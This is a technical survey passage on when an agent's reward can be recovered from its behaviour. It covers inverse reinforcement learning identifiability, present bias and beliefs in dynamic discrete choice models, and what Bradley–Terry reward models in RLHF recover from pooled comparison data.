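The ambiguity arises because the value of an action mixes immediate reward with the future. Two agents who share a reward but discount differently, or live in different environments, mix them differently. Cao and colleagues show that an observer of both can recover the reward up to a constant if the two decision problems are "value-distinguishing". This means that whenever two functions *w* and *w̃* satisfy

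w(s) − γ₁ E₁[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ₂ E₂[w̃(s′)] for every state and action,

at least one of them is constant. Put in terms of shaping, as in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), no non-trivial pair of potentials changes the reward in the same way in both environments.

This condition is hard to check directly, but *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) reduces it to calculating the rank of a matrix. Each action contributes a block with I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, where T₁ and T₂ contain that action's transition probabilities in the two environments. The blocks for all the actions are stacked to form the matrix. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2*n* − 1. For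 three agents, the corresponding matrix must have rank 3*n* − 1.

If only the discount factor differs, the test is simpler. The differences between the first action's transition matrix and each of the others, stacked into one matrix, must have rank *n* − 1, so the actions must differ enough in where they lead. In the two-state example, the transition matrix for staying minus the one for moving has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its rank is 1, as required, so two discount factors are enough.

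To recover the rewards by hand, we set the reward for staying in state 1 to zero and let *x* be the reward for staying in state 2 and *y* the reward for moving there. Both agents' equal frequencies at a discount factor of 0.5 imply *y* = −*x*. At 0.9, the first agent's frequencies imply *y* = −9*x*, so *x* and *y* are both zero for her. The second agent's frequencies imply *y* = −8 − 9*x*, which together with *y* = −*x* gives *x* = −1 and *y* = 1. The reward for returning then follows from her choices in state 2.

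A second environment with the same discount factor would also work, such as one where half of all attempted moves fail and she is rewarded for the attempt.

In practice, the two situations must differ enough that small measurement errors don't become large errors in the estimate of *x*. If the second discount factor were 0.51, the coefficient 9 would shrink to about 1.04, making the two equations nearly the same. Errors in the measured log frequencies would then grow about 25-fold in the estimate of *x*. Cao and colleagues warn about this problem, and Rolland and colleagues give a margin by which an estimated matrix must pass the rank test before the observer can trust the result.

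In simulations, the test is often easy to pass. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair passed. A pair of environments on a 100-square grid also passed, with random slips twice as common in one as in the other.

However, Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of agents is enough to identify the reward if some part of the state changes independently of everything else, including what the agent does. Suppose a gardener's day is better when the sun shines, whatever she works on. She can't affect the weather, so her love of sunshine changes none of her decisions in any climate, and the observer can't detect it. Such problems are common in economics, where firms respond to demand and market prices they don't control.

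If we know the form of the reward, we may not need a second environment. For example, when the reward depends only on the current state, observing one softmax agent is enough if the actions pass the simpler rank test. In the two-state example, this assumption would rule out the second agent's reward, because she receives different amounts for staying in state 1 and leaving it.

Rolland and colleagues also study a firm that invests while its productivity fluctuates for reasons outside its control. With 400 states, the matrix has rank 552, well short of the 799 required. But if the observer knows that profit is a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, the firm's behaviour in two environments determines all three weights exactly.

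### An agent with a deadline

An observer can sometimes recover the reward from one agent in one environment if the agent has a deadline, because the future matters less to the agent as the deadline approaches. Kim and colleagues (2021) studied softmax agents with a fixed number of steps, a reward that doesn't change over time and actions whose results are certain. Cao and colleagues extended this analysis to actions whose results are uncertain.

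In the last step the agent has no future to consider, so we can read the differences between immediate rewards directly from the choice frequencies. With a temperature of 1, the second agent in the two-state example moves from state 1 in the last step 73% of the time, because she receives a reward of 1 for moving and never incurs the penalty for being in state 2. The first agent moves half the time. One step earlier, the frequencies also depend on how much better it is to face the last choice in one state than in the other. The frequencies in these two steps determine the reward up to a constant.

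When each action has only one possible result, the general conditions for identifying reward are that the agent can reach every state from her starting point, and that she can either stay at the starting point or leave and return by two routes whose lengths have no common factor greater than 1. If she can stay, and every state is at most *d* moves away, *d* + 1 steps are enough. If she has two such round trips, of lengths R and R′, it takes at most *d* + RR′ steps. When results are uncertain, the observer needs *n* plans of action that divide the agent's discounted time among the *n* states in linearly independent ways.

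The condition on round trips excludes cases where the timing of every visit is fixed. Suppose a commuter must alternate between home and work and can choose only her route. If we add *c* to her reward at home and subtract *c*/γ from her reward at work, the changes cancel over each round trip. She would choose the same route, so her choice can't show whether she prefers being at home to being at work.

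### Environments that the observer designs

An observer who can choose the agent's environments needs only a few of them to learn about her reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh consider an agent who always takes a best action and whose reward depends only on her state. The observer first pairs up the states and, within each pair, lets her stay or switch to the other state. Her choice shows which state has the higher reward. One experiment can test every pair at once, so the observer uses a knockout tournament to find the best state, then another to find the worst.

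In each state other than the best and worst, the agent can either stay for good or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best otherwise. The observer halves the range for α after each choice until α is close to the value at which the agent is indifferent. Lotteries measure an ordinary utility function in the same way. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of states and ε is the permitted error when rewards run from 0 to 1. With 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, about 27 experiments would do. The recovered reward function is unique up to scale and an added constant.

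Amin and Singh admit that such control over the environment is unrealistic. In a more practical version, the observer can only build walls in a maze. An agent who walks straight to square X may care only about X, or may also like a square Y on the way. Suppose new walls put X 11 steps away and Y 4 steps away, and the agent now goes to Y and stays there. Then Y is rewarding too, and with a discount factor of 0.8, its reward must be at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of X's.

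Amin and Singh tested how well behaviour reveals reward in mazes of 100 squares, where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Even for the best method that used a single maze, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5. They propose choosing each new maze to guarantee ruling out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible, and prove that this takes only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

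### When the ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity about the reward is a problem only if the rewards that fit the data give different answers for the observer's purpose. In the two-state example, an observer can use either reward to train a machine to behave like the agent at the same discount factor, but the two rewards give different predictions of what she would do if she became more patient.

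One environment is also enough to compare policies. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the differences in value between policies stay the same. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore use log π(a|s), the logarithm of the agent's choice frequencies, as a stand-in for the reward. It gives the right difference in value between any two policies, though it generally isn't her true reward.

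This applies when the menu of actions shrinks, for example because a platform removes an option or a hospital restricts its treatments. The observer can predict how the agent would then behave, and how much reward she would gain or lose, without knowing her reward function.

These comparisons hold only for the original discount factor and transition probabilities. In the two-state example with a discount factor of 0.5, always staying in state 1 and always moving are worth the same under both rewards. At 0.9, they are still equal under the first reward, but always staying is worth about 4.2 more under the second.

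Predicting behaviour in a new environment requires more data, though it may not require recovering the reward itself. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also aims to generalise to new tasks, by observing an agent over several others. Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition: the observed agents are enough if watching another agent in the new environment would not narrow the class of rewards any further.

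One example is a grid in which wind pushes the agent around. The wind changes independently of the agent's actions, so the reward is never identifiable. But observing four agents, each with a different distribution of winds, was enough to train an optimal agent for any other distribution.

Skalse and colleagues are more pessimistic about new environments, because they let the reward depend on where an action leads. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. A reward of 1 in either case has the same average as 100 for A and −98 for B, so the agent behaves the same way under both. If the action always leads to A in the new environment, the first reward gives 1 and the second gives 100. They prove that, wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fits the old data can take any expected value in the new environment.

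This worst case disappears if the reward depends only on the state and action, as Cao et al. and Rolland et al. assume, but potential shaping remains.

### Choosing one reward from the class

When the data can't narrow the class any further, the observer can add an assumption that selects one member. Econometricians usually choose a normalisation, such as setting the reward of one action to zero in every state. Van der Laan and colleagues generalise this, so that it is enough to know the average reward in each state under some reference policy. If a separate data set records the rewards of people who followed that policy, the observer can use their averages without assuming anything about a particular action.

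A normalisation can easily be wrong. Suppose we observe the second agent at a discount factor of 0.5 and assume that her reward for staying is zero in both states. Only the first agent's reward fits both her choices and this assumption, so we would conclude that she cares about nothing and would be just as indifferent at 0.9. In fact, her reward for staying in state 2 is −1. Setting an action's reward to zero is more reasonable when the action is a real outside option, such as buying nothing, but even then someone may prefer buying nothing in one state to buying nothing in another.

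Van der Laan and colleagues show how to compute valid confidence intervals for the results once a normalisation has been chosen. Flexible machine learning methods estimate the choice frequencies and transition probabilities well, but errors in these estimates can bias any quantity calculated from them. The method adds a correction that removes the main part of this bias. In large samples, and under some technical conditions, the corrected estimates are as precise as the data allow. The intervals cover only sampling error, so they don't account for error from a wrong normalisation.

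An observer may instead assume that the reward is simple. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that may change over time. These are even harder to recover, because each state's reward can take a different value at every step. One of their methods searches for the reward that changes least often. It works backwards from the deadline, extending each period for as long as one constant reward can explain the agent's behaviour, and then starts a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest number of changes in reasonable computing time. However, several rewards may tie for the fewest changes, and the agent's real reward may change more often than this minimum.

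Their other method assumes that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of a few unknown features, and looks for the fewest features that fit the behaviour. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they solve an easier, approximate problem. This comes close to splitting a reward into components, but the components are not unique. If two features explain the behaviour, so do their sum and difference, with suitable new weights.

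### How much data it takes

The results on identifiability assume that the observer knows the choice frequencies exactly, but with a limited number of demonstrations the observer can only estimate them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) bounds the resulting error for softmax agents with a deadline when the observer models the reward as a weighted sum of known features. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, so a hundred times as many demonstrations reduce it a hundredfold. Earlier bounds would fall only tenfold, because they were inversely proportional to the square root of that number. The guarantee holds even if the agent's behaviour doesn't fit the model exactly, in which case the error is relative to the best-fitting reward. If the model is right and each action has only one possible result, no method can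 do much better.

The improvement applies both to predicting the agent's behaviour and to estimating the weights in her reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure error in the weights by how strongly changing them affects the fit to her behaviour. An error that leaves her predicted behaviour unchanged therefore counts as zero, however large it is, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not reduce it.

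## Separating temptation and bias from reward in sequential behaviour

An observer who knows how an agent turns her reward into actions can work backwards from the actions to the reward. This worked well for softmax agents because their only mistakes are random, but people also make systematic mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats every choice as roughly optimal may predict the smoking very well and still infer the wrong values for this person.

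### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term planner for the rule *p* that turns an agent's reward function R into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (*p*, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if *p*(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer has complete knowledge of the environment and of what the agent does in every state, so further observation would add nothing.

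Suppose a woman orders the burger whenever salad and a burger are on the menu. Even such consistent behaviour is compatible with every reward function, because for any reward function R there is a planner that ignores R and returns her policy π.

| Planner | Reward for salad | Reward for burger |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | 0 | 1 |
| Picks the worst option | 0 | −1 |
| Always orders a burger, whatever the reward | 0 | 0 |
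| Gives in to burgers, otherwise picks the best option | 4 | 1 |

Most people who knew her would choose the last row, but her orders fit all four.

The second row is an example of a general construction. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that does with R what *p* does with −R. Then −*p* applied to −R gives the same policy as *p* applied to R, so a perfect maximiser of R acts exactly like a perfect minimiser of −R. It follows that whenever the pair (*p*, R) is compatible with the observed behaviour, (−*p*, −R) is too.

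The same is true of the softmax model. If we reverse the sign of both the reward and the temperature λ, every Q(s, a) changes sign too, so Q(s, a)/λ and the choice probabilities stay the same. An observer who requires λ to be positive is assuming that the agent tends to choose what is better for her. This assumption about the planner is reasonable, but her choices can't confirm it.

A second environment can remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, but it can't distinguish these twins, because they behave identically everywhere. Rankings of menus have the same limitation, since someone who ranks menus by U could in principle be trying to get the worst menu according to −U.

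The consequences could be severe if a machine acts on the inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues: whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function for which its regret (the reward it forgoes) is at least half the largest regret possible. An observer who can't rule out any reward function therefore can't guarantee that the machine's regret will be below that level.

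### Why the simplest explanation is the wrong one

A natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any program that produces a compatible pair needs only a few extra lines to produce the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.

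Three useless pairs come close to that minimum:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the same reward function multiplied by −1.

Each needs only a description of π and a few more lines of code. The pair we would consider correct probably needs much more. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner would have to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so a correct pair would have to include whose judgement it follows.

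They conjecture that the correct pair is more complex, and support this with examples but no proof. The problem with opposite rewards doesn't depend on this conjecture. Turning (*p*, R) into (−*p*, −R) takes only two minus signs, so simplicity is hardly a reason to prefer one over the other.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so one could design a language in which the correct pair is a single character, but only by already knowing the correct pair. Penalising long running times doesn't help either. Requiring a simple planner fails because always taking the best immediate action is about as simple as a planner can be, and requiring a simple reward fails because a reward of zero is even simpler.

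### How strong the assumptions have to be

People judge each other's wishes and weaknesses, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions not learned from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable reward or a reasonable way to pursue it.

A weak assumption isn't enough. Ruling out planners that minimise reward removes the opposite twin of a maximiser, but not the woman who gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does, because she is perfectly rational. Assuming that people are rational apart from random noise is much stronger and makes reward recoverable up to shaping, but this assumption fails for the smoker. A useful assumption has to allow for mistakes while limiting the form they can take.

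It also has to cover beliefs. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. The two rewards are opposites, and Alice is rational in both cases.

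An observer who could read the procedure in Alice's head would know which of two procedures she was following. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half; the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half. This tells the observer more than behaviour alone would, but the observer must know which quantity in her head represents the chance of winning, which is itself a hard problem.

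A similar ambiguity arises when someone influences the agent. If she buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, at least two explanations predict the same purchases. She may now want the product and be buying it rationally, or the advertisement may have overridden her wants without changing them.

### Present bias and the need for two decision dates

The most common way to limit the possible mistakes is to assume a known bias and estimate its strength. The best-studied case is present bias, in which a factor β below 1 multiplies all future rewards. If the agent also has an ordinary discount factor δ, a future reward *t* periods away is worth βδᵗ times its size. For example, an agent with β = 0.6 and δ = 1 might choose between 10 at one date and 15 a period later.

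| Agent | 10 now | 15 in one period | 10 in one period | 15 in two periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-bias factor of 0.6 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Ordinary discount factor of 0.6 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 5.4 |

A present-biased agent and an ordinary discounter both take 10 now over 15 later. When both rewards are delayed by another period, the present-biased agent switches to 15, but the ordinary discounter still prefers 10.

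An observer therefore needs to see the agent choose both when the smaller reward is immediate and when both rewards are delayed. Taking 10 now instead of waiting for 15 shows only that βδ is below 2/3. Choosing 15 when both rewards are delayed shows that δ is above 2/3, because β then applies to both rewards and cancels. Together, the two choices imply that β is below 1.

This is a Strotz agent whose commitment utilities are 10 and 15, but who acts on utilities of 10 and 9 when the options are close. The choice she makes from a distance reveals her considered ranking, as in Noor's method with delays.

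The argument assumes that each reward is worth the same whenever it arrives. If the smaller reward were worth only 8 after a delay, an ordinary discounter with a factor of 0.6 would value it at 4.8, less than 5.4, and would also switch. Because a change in the reward can look like a bias, the observer has to assume that no such change occurs.

### A detour as a choice of menu

Outside experiments, few people get to choose between two binding delayed rewards, but they do choose routes, and a route determines which temptations they will face. Evans and colleagues study agents who walk across a small grid to find lunch. The grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. The shortest way to the café leads past the second branch.

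Alice takes the shortest route and ends up at the second branch of the donut shop. This is a poor route whatever she wants, because if she wanted donuts, the first branch was closer. Beth takes a longer route and eats at the café.

Present bias explains both. Suppose the donuts are worth 10 when the agent reaches the shop and the café meal is worth 15 one period later. Taking the longer way reduces the meal's value to 14.

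| Plan | Value at the start, with β = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| Short way, then donuts | 6 |
| Short way, then the café | 9 |
| Long way to the café | 8.4 |

At the door of the donut shop, donuts are worth 10 and the café 9, so either woman would go in. Alice is naive and expects to walk past, so she values the short way at 9 and the long way at 8.4, and takes the short way. Beth is sophisticated and knows she would go in, so she values the short way at 6 and takes the long way.

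The short way is the menu {donuts, café}, and the long way is the singleton menu {café}, with a detour that lowers utility by 1. An agent who is never tempted would not take the detour. Beth would take it even if it lowered her utility by up to 5, which is the difference in commitment utility between the café and the donuts. The longest detour she would take measures that difference, but it shows only that β is at most 2/3, since above that she would have resisted the donuts and had no reason to avoid them. If she had self-control costs of the kind Gul and Pesendorfer describe, she might take the same detour to spare herself the effort of resisting, so one detour doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

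Alice's walk itself includes two decisions made at different times. She passes up the nearer donut shop while the donuts are still some way off, then chooses donuts when they are in front of her. If β = 0.6, the café must be worth more than 10 to her, or she would have gone to the nearer shop, and less than 16.7, or she would have walked on to the café. A smaller β would allow a larger value for the café, so the walk is consistent with a range of pairs of β and café value.

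Evans and colleagues model an agent who divides the value of an outcome *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*. This hyperbolic discounting produces the same kind of reversal. A naive agent predicts her next choice as if she would still be discounting from today, while a sophisticated agent resets the distance to zero, because she will be discounting from the time of that choice.

### Inferring beliefs, biases and reward together

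Evans and colleagues use the same walks to infer the agent's utilities, her beliefs, how strongly she discounts, how noisy her choices are, and whether she is naive, sophisticated or unbiased. They start by giving every value within fixed limits equal probability, then use Bayes' rule to give more probability to the combinations that make the observed route likely.

Several explanations often fit the same behaviour. If Beth went the long way when the noodle shop was closed, she may have wanted noodles and believed it was open. If she knew it was closed, her route is not evidence about whether she likes noodles. Very noisy choice would also explain her route.

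With more walks, the inferred preference can differ from the option chosen most often. In one test, the agent eats donuts twice and goes to the café once, by a longer route. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. A group of 120 subjects, who had seen two earlier visits to the café and knew that the agent's beliefs were accurate, rated temptation as the best explanation of both routes. Other subjects, who lacked this information, more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences, as the model also predicted. For the three walks, 54% of 50 subjects thought that the agent preferred the café. With so few subjects, this is compatible with an even split, which is still far from what simply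 counting visits would give.

Agreement with human judges is limited evidence for the model. It suggests that the model has captured some of the assumptions people share, but the agents were drawings on a grid, and the subjects had no way to check their answers. The figure of 0.59 also depends on the starting probabilities, and rises if very noisy choice is given a lower one. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human opinion.

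### Estimating present bias from choice frequencies

Economists face the same problem with records of real decisions. Their models of repeated choice under uncertainty, known as dynamic discrete choice models, use the softmax rule. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, add present bias and assume the agent is sophisticated. They prove that for any β and any δ, some utilities fit the choice frequencies perfectly. Setting the utility of one action to zero makes these utilities unique for each pair of β and δ. The frequencies alone therefore provide no evidence of present bias.

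The usual remedy is an exclusion restriction, the assumption that an action is equally rewarding now in two situations but leads to different outcomes later. Suppose a mosquito net costs two households the same today, but one expects more malaria next season. Any difference in how often they buy nets then shows how much they care about the future.

With two dates, a restriction of this kind reveals only the product βδ. A third date can separate the factors, because someone at the first date weights the second by βδ and the third by βδ², so the ratio of the weights is δ. With longer horizons, several pairs of β and δ may fit the observed choices. Abbring and colleagues show that two exclusion restrictions usually leave finitely many pairs. For a ten-period problem with restrictions in the first two periods, there are at most 9 × 8 = 72. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount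 Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, had already found that one restriction may leave several possible values even for an ordinary discount factor.

Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, uses a deadline instead. When sophisticated agents have a fixed number of periods, changes in their choice frequencies over time determine β, δ and the utilities exactly.

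β can be hard to estimate even when it is identifiable in theory. If β is 0.6 and δ is 1, an agent weights the next two periods by 0.6 each. If β is 0.65 and δ is 0.92, the weights are about 0.60 and 0.55. It takes a lot of data to tell these agents apart. Abbring and colleagues find in simulations that βδ can be estimated precisely, but β and δ separately much less so. They attribute this to the exclusion restrictions, which don't directly capture preference reversals. They think people's willingness to restrict their own future choices is a more promising source of identification, but they had not seen anyone use it formally for a model of this kind.

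Naivety adds a third factor, the β that the agent expects to have later. Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, estimated all three from women's decisions about mammograms and found evidence of both present bias and naivety. In the published version, they claimed that exclusion restrictions identify the model for almost all data sets it can generate. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, show that this claim has no implications for whether the model is identified.

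Fang and Wang's argument requires a model with more equations than unknowns. Such a model can produce only a tiny fraction of conceivable data sets, and "almost all" in their proof allows exceptions for any fraction that small, so the exceptions include every data set the model can produce. Abbring and Daljord illustrate this with two models. In the first, two measurements both equal *a*, so *a* can be recovered from the data. In the second, three measurements all equal *a*₁ + *a*₂, so only the sum can be recovered, just as only the sum *u* + *v* can be recovered from choices between menus. Both models are identified under Fang and Wang's definition.

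The comment invalidates the proof but doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Abbring and colleagues think Fang and Wang's model may well be identified. Until somebody proves that it is, the estimates of naivety are hard to interpret, because other values might fit the same decisions equally well.

Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2020), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, allow a population to contain several types of people. They give conditions under which the data determine the preferences of time-consistent and sophisticated people exactly, but only narrow the preferences of naive and partly naive people to a range. This makes sense because a naive person's expectations are an additional unknown. Using data from a programme that provided insecticide-treated nets in rural Odisha, India, they classify about two-thirds of the sample as time-inconsistent. They estimate that the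 underinvestment caused by present bias costs about four times the price of a net.

### A known bias can still hide the reward

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, ask what an agent's behaviour reveals about her reward when the observer knows exactly how she discounts. In their example, the agent can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, then enjoy benefits worth 30. At either of the first two steps, she can instead go home for 0. She divides a reward *t* steps away by 1 + *t*.

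At the start, buying the membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. A naive agent buys the membership and doesn't use it, while a sophisticated agent never buys it. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute agent, who keeps to her original plan and exercises.

For softmax versions of the naive and sophisticated agents, they prove that behaviour determines the reward up to a modified form of potential shaping, which shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. This modified shaping has no simple formula, so one has to calculate it backwards from the final step.

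In the gym example, we can see how much this leaves open by comparing the naive agent, whom we'll call the procrastinator, with a collector who simply likes owning memberships.

| Reward for | Procrastinator | Collector |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| The benefits of exercise | 30 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

At the start, both the procrastinator and the collector value buying a membership 1 more than going home. At the gym, they value exercising 1 less than going home. At a temperature of 1, both buy a membership 73% of the time and, having bought one, exercise 27% of the time. This holds whether the collector discounts as the procrastinator does or doesn't discount at all. So we can't tell from this behaviour whether an agent is biased, and even if we know the bias, we can't identify the reward.

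The two would need different advice because, without discounting, exercise is worth −16 + 30 = 14 to the procrastinator and −1 to the collector. Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. In almost any environment that eventually ends, if the agent weights the next step differently from the discount factor we want to apply, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but makes a different policy optimal under our discount factor.

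A choice between menus would distinguish the two women. Suppose each could choose between the ordinary membership and one that obliges her to exercise. The procrastinator would be indifferent, because she expects to exercise anyway. The collector would prefer the ordinary membership, because the obligation would only make her worse off. A sophisticated agent with the procrastinator's rewards would choose the binding membership.

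### Separating beliefs from reward

Beliefs raise the same difficulty as discounting. If someone walks to a noodle shop that may be closed, her choice depends on how likely she thinks it is to be open, multiplied by how much she likes noodles. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count the unknowns in a standard model where the discount factor, the reward and the beliefs are all free. With ten states and two actions, the model has 211 unknowns, but the choice frequencies provide only ten numbers.

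Most researchers fix the beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that the agent knows the true probabilities. The observer can then estimate these from the data and solve for the reward. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. They point out that newer methods that never estimate the probabilities still rely on it, because they substitute what actually happened next for what the agent expected.

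The opposite approach is to fix the reward and solve for the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the reward is 1 for winning and 0 for losing. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, an analyst can then infer from the direction of the serves how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues attribute the servers' suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. This approach works in sport because the rules define the reward, which is true of few other settings.

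Decisions under uncertainty can also help an observer infer preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies people who repeatedly make a yes-or-no decision and may err in either direction. Suppose a doctor considers a missed disease four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. She should treat whenever the chance of disease is above 20%. An observer can infer this threshold from her choices if she sees many doubtful cases, but not if every patient is almost certainly ill or almost certainly healthy. The paper shows that the observer can recover the exact trade-off between the two errors even from some decision makers who don't choose optimally.

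Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that this can't hold for every kind of suboptimal choice. A doctor would have the same threshold if they considered both errors equally bad but believed the chance of disease was 50% when it was really 20%.

Some researchers include the effort of thinking in the model. Rawat and Rust describe work by Hoiles and colleagues in which the agent chooses how much information to acquire about her situation and incurs a penalty for acquiring it. The observer tests whether her choices fit such a model and, if they do, estimates her reward and the penalty together. The model treats her ignorance as a choice, which limits the mistakes it can explain.

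Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on recovering the rewards of agents with limited rationality, or on telling whether poor choices come from an inability to optimise or from irrational beliefs. Knowing the reward isn't enough to tell these two causes apart. For example, a tennis player who serves in the wrong direction too often may misjudge the odds, or may judge them correctly but fail to work out the best mixture of serves.

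## What comparison data identify in preference models

Developers of language models often need a reward for answers that are hard to score. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward function, called a reward model, to the choices. They then train the language model to give answers with a high reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Each comparison is a choice from a menu of two options, and the data usually combine choices by many people without recording who made them.

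### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score r(x, y). The probability that someone prefers *y* to *y*′ is

P(y over y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

This is the softmax rule for two actions at a temperature of 1. Under this rule, people choose the better answer about 73% of the time when its reward is higher by 1, and about 88% of the time when its reward is higher by 2.

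Only differences between answers to the same prompt enter the formula. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the score is therefore determined only up to a constant. Each prompt has its own constant, so an observer can't tell whether a good answer to a medical question is worth more than a good poem. These constants don't affect the usual training method, which maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the language model's original behaviour. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one, so a constant added to the reward of every answer to a prompt cancels.

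As in inverse reinforcement learning, the scale of the reward depends on how noisy we assume people's choices to be. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) lets the noise differ between prompts, so comparisons determine only each reward difference divided by its prompt's noise level.

Unlike the constant, the scale affects training, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β. If annotators find it hard to check the answers to a legal question, their choices will split almost evenly and the fitted reward differences will be small. The language model will then change its behaviour little on that question, however much the right answer matters.

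### What a good or bad fit shows

The Bradley–Terry model makes a testable prediction. Because score differences add up in the model, people who prefer *a* to *b* 73% of the time and *b* to *c* 73% of the time must prefer *a* to *c* 88% of the time. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures departures from the model with a quantity called triangle-curl, which is zero exactly when the model holds. When triangle-curl isn't zero, a larger neural network can't remove the resulting error, at least under some technical conditions.

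Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to data that violate its assumptions still produces a reward function. Pukdee and colleagues prove that this reward function defines the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Two developers who ask the same people about different pairs can therefore get different reward functions, even with unlimited data.

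A perfect fit doesn't show that the scores are anybody's reward, either. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model also fits whenever the preferred and rejected answers come from two independent sources. For example, a developer might label every answer from a strong language model as better than every answer from a weak one, without asking annotators to compare any of them. The score of an answer is then the natural logarithm of how many times as often the strong model gives it as the weak one does, so an answer that the strong model gives three times as often gets a score of 1.1.

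### Pooling people with different rewards

Suppose 30% of people gain 6 from getting answer A instead of answer B, and the other 70% lose 1. The average gain is 0.3 × 6 − 0.7 × 1 = 1.1. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, the first group picks A 99.8% of the time and the second picks it 26.9% of the time. Together they pick A 48.8% of the time, so a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices scores A about 0.05 below B, even though A is better on average.

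A stronger preference among the minority would barely change the fitted difference, because its members already pick A nearly every time. If they gained 60 instead of 6, the average gain would be 17.3, but the fitted difference would still be about −0.05.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) explains this bias for rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features. When the feature differences between answers follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights are an average of people's weights in which each person counts in proportion to the variance of her choices, so more predictable people count for less. For a single comparison, this variance is 0.197 for someone with a gap of 1 and 0.0025 for someone with a gap of 6.

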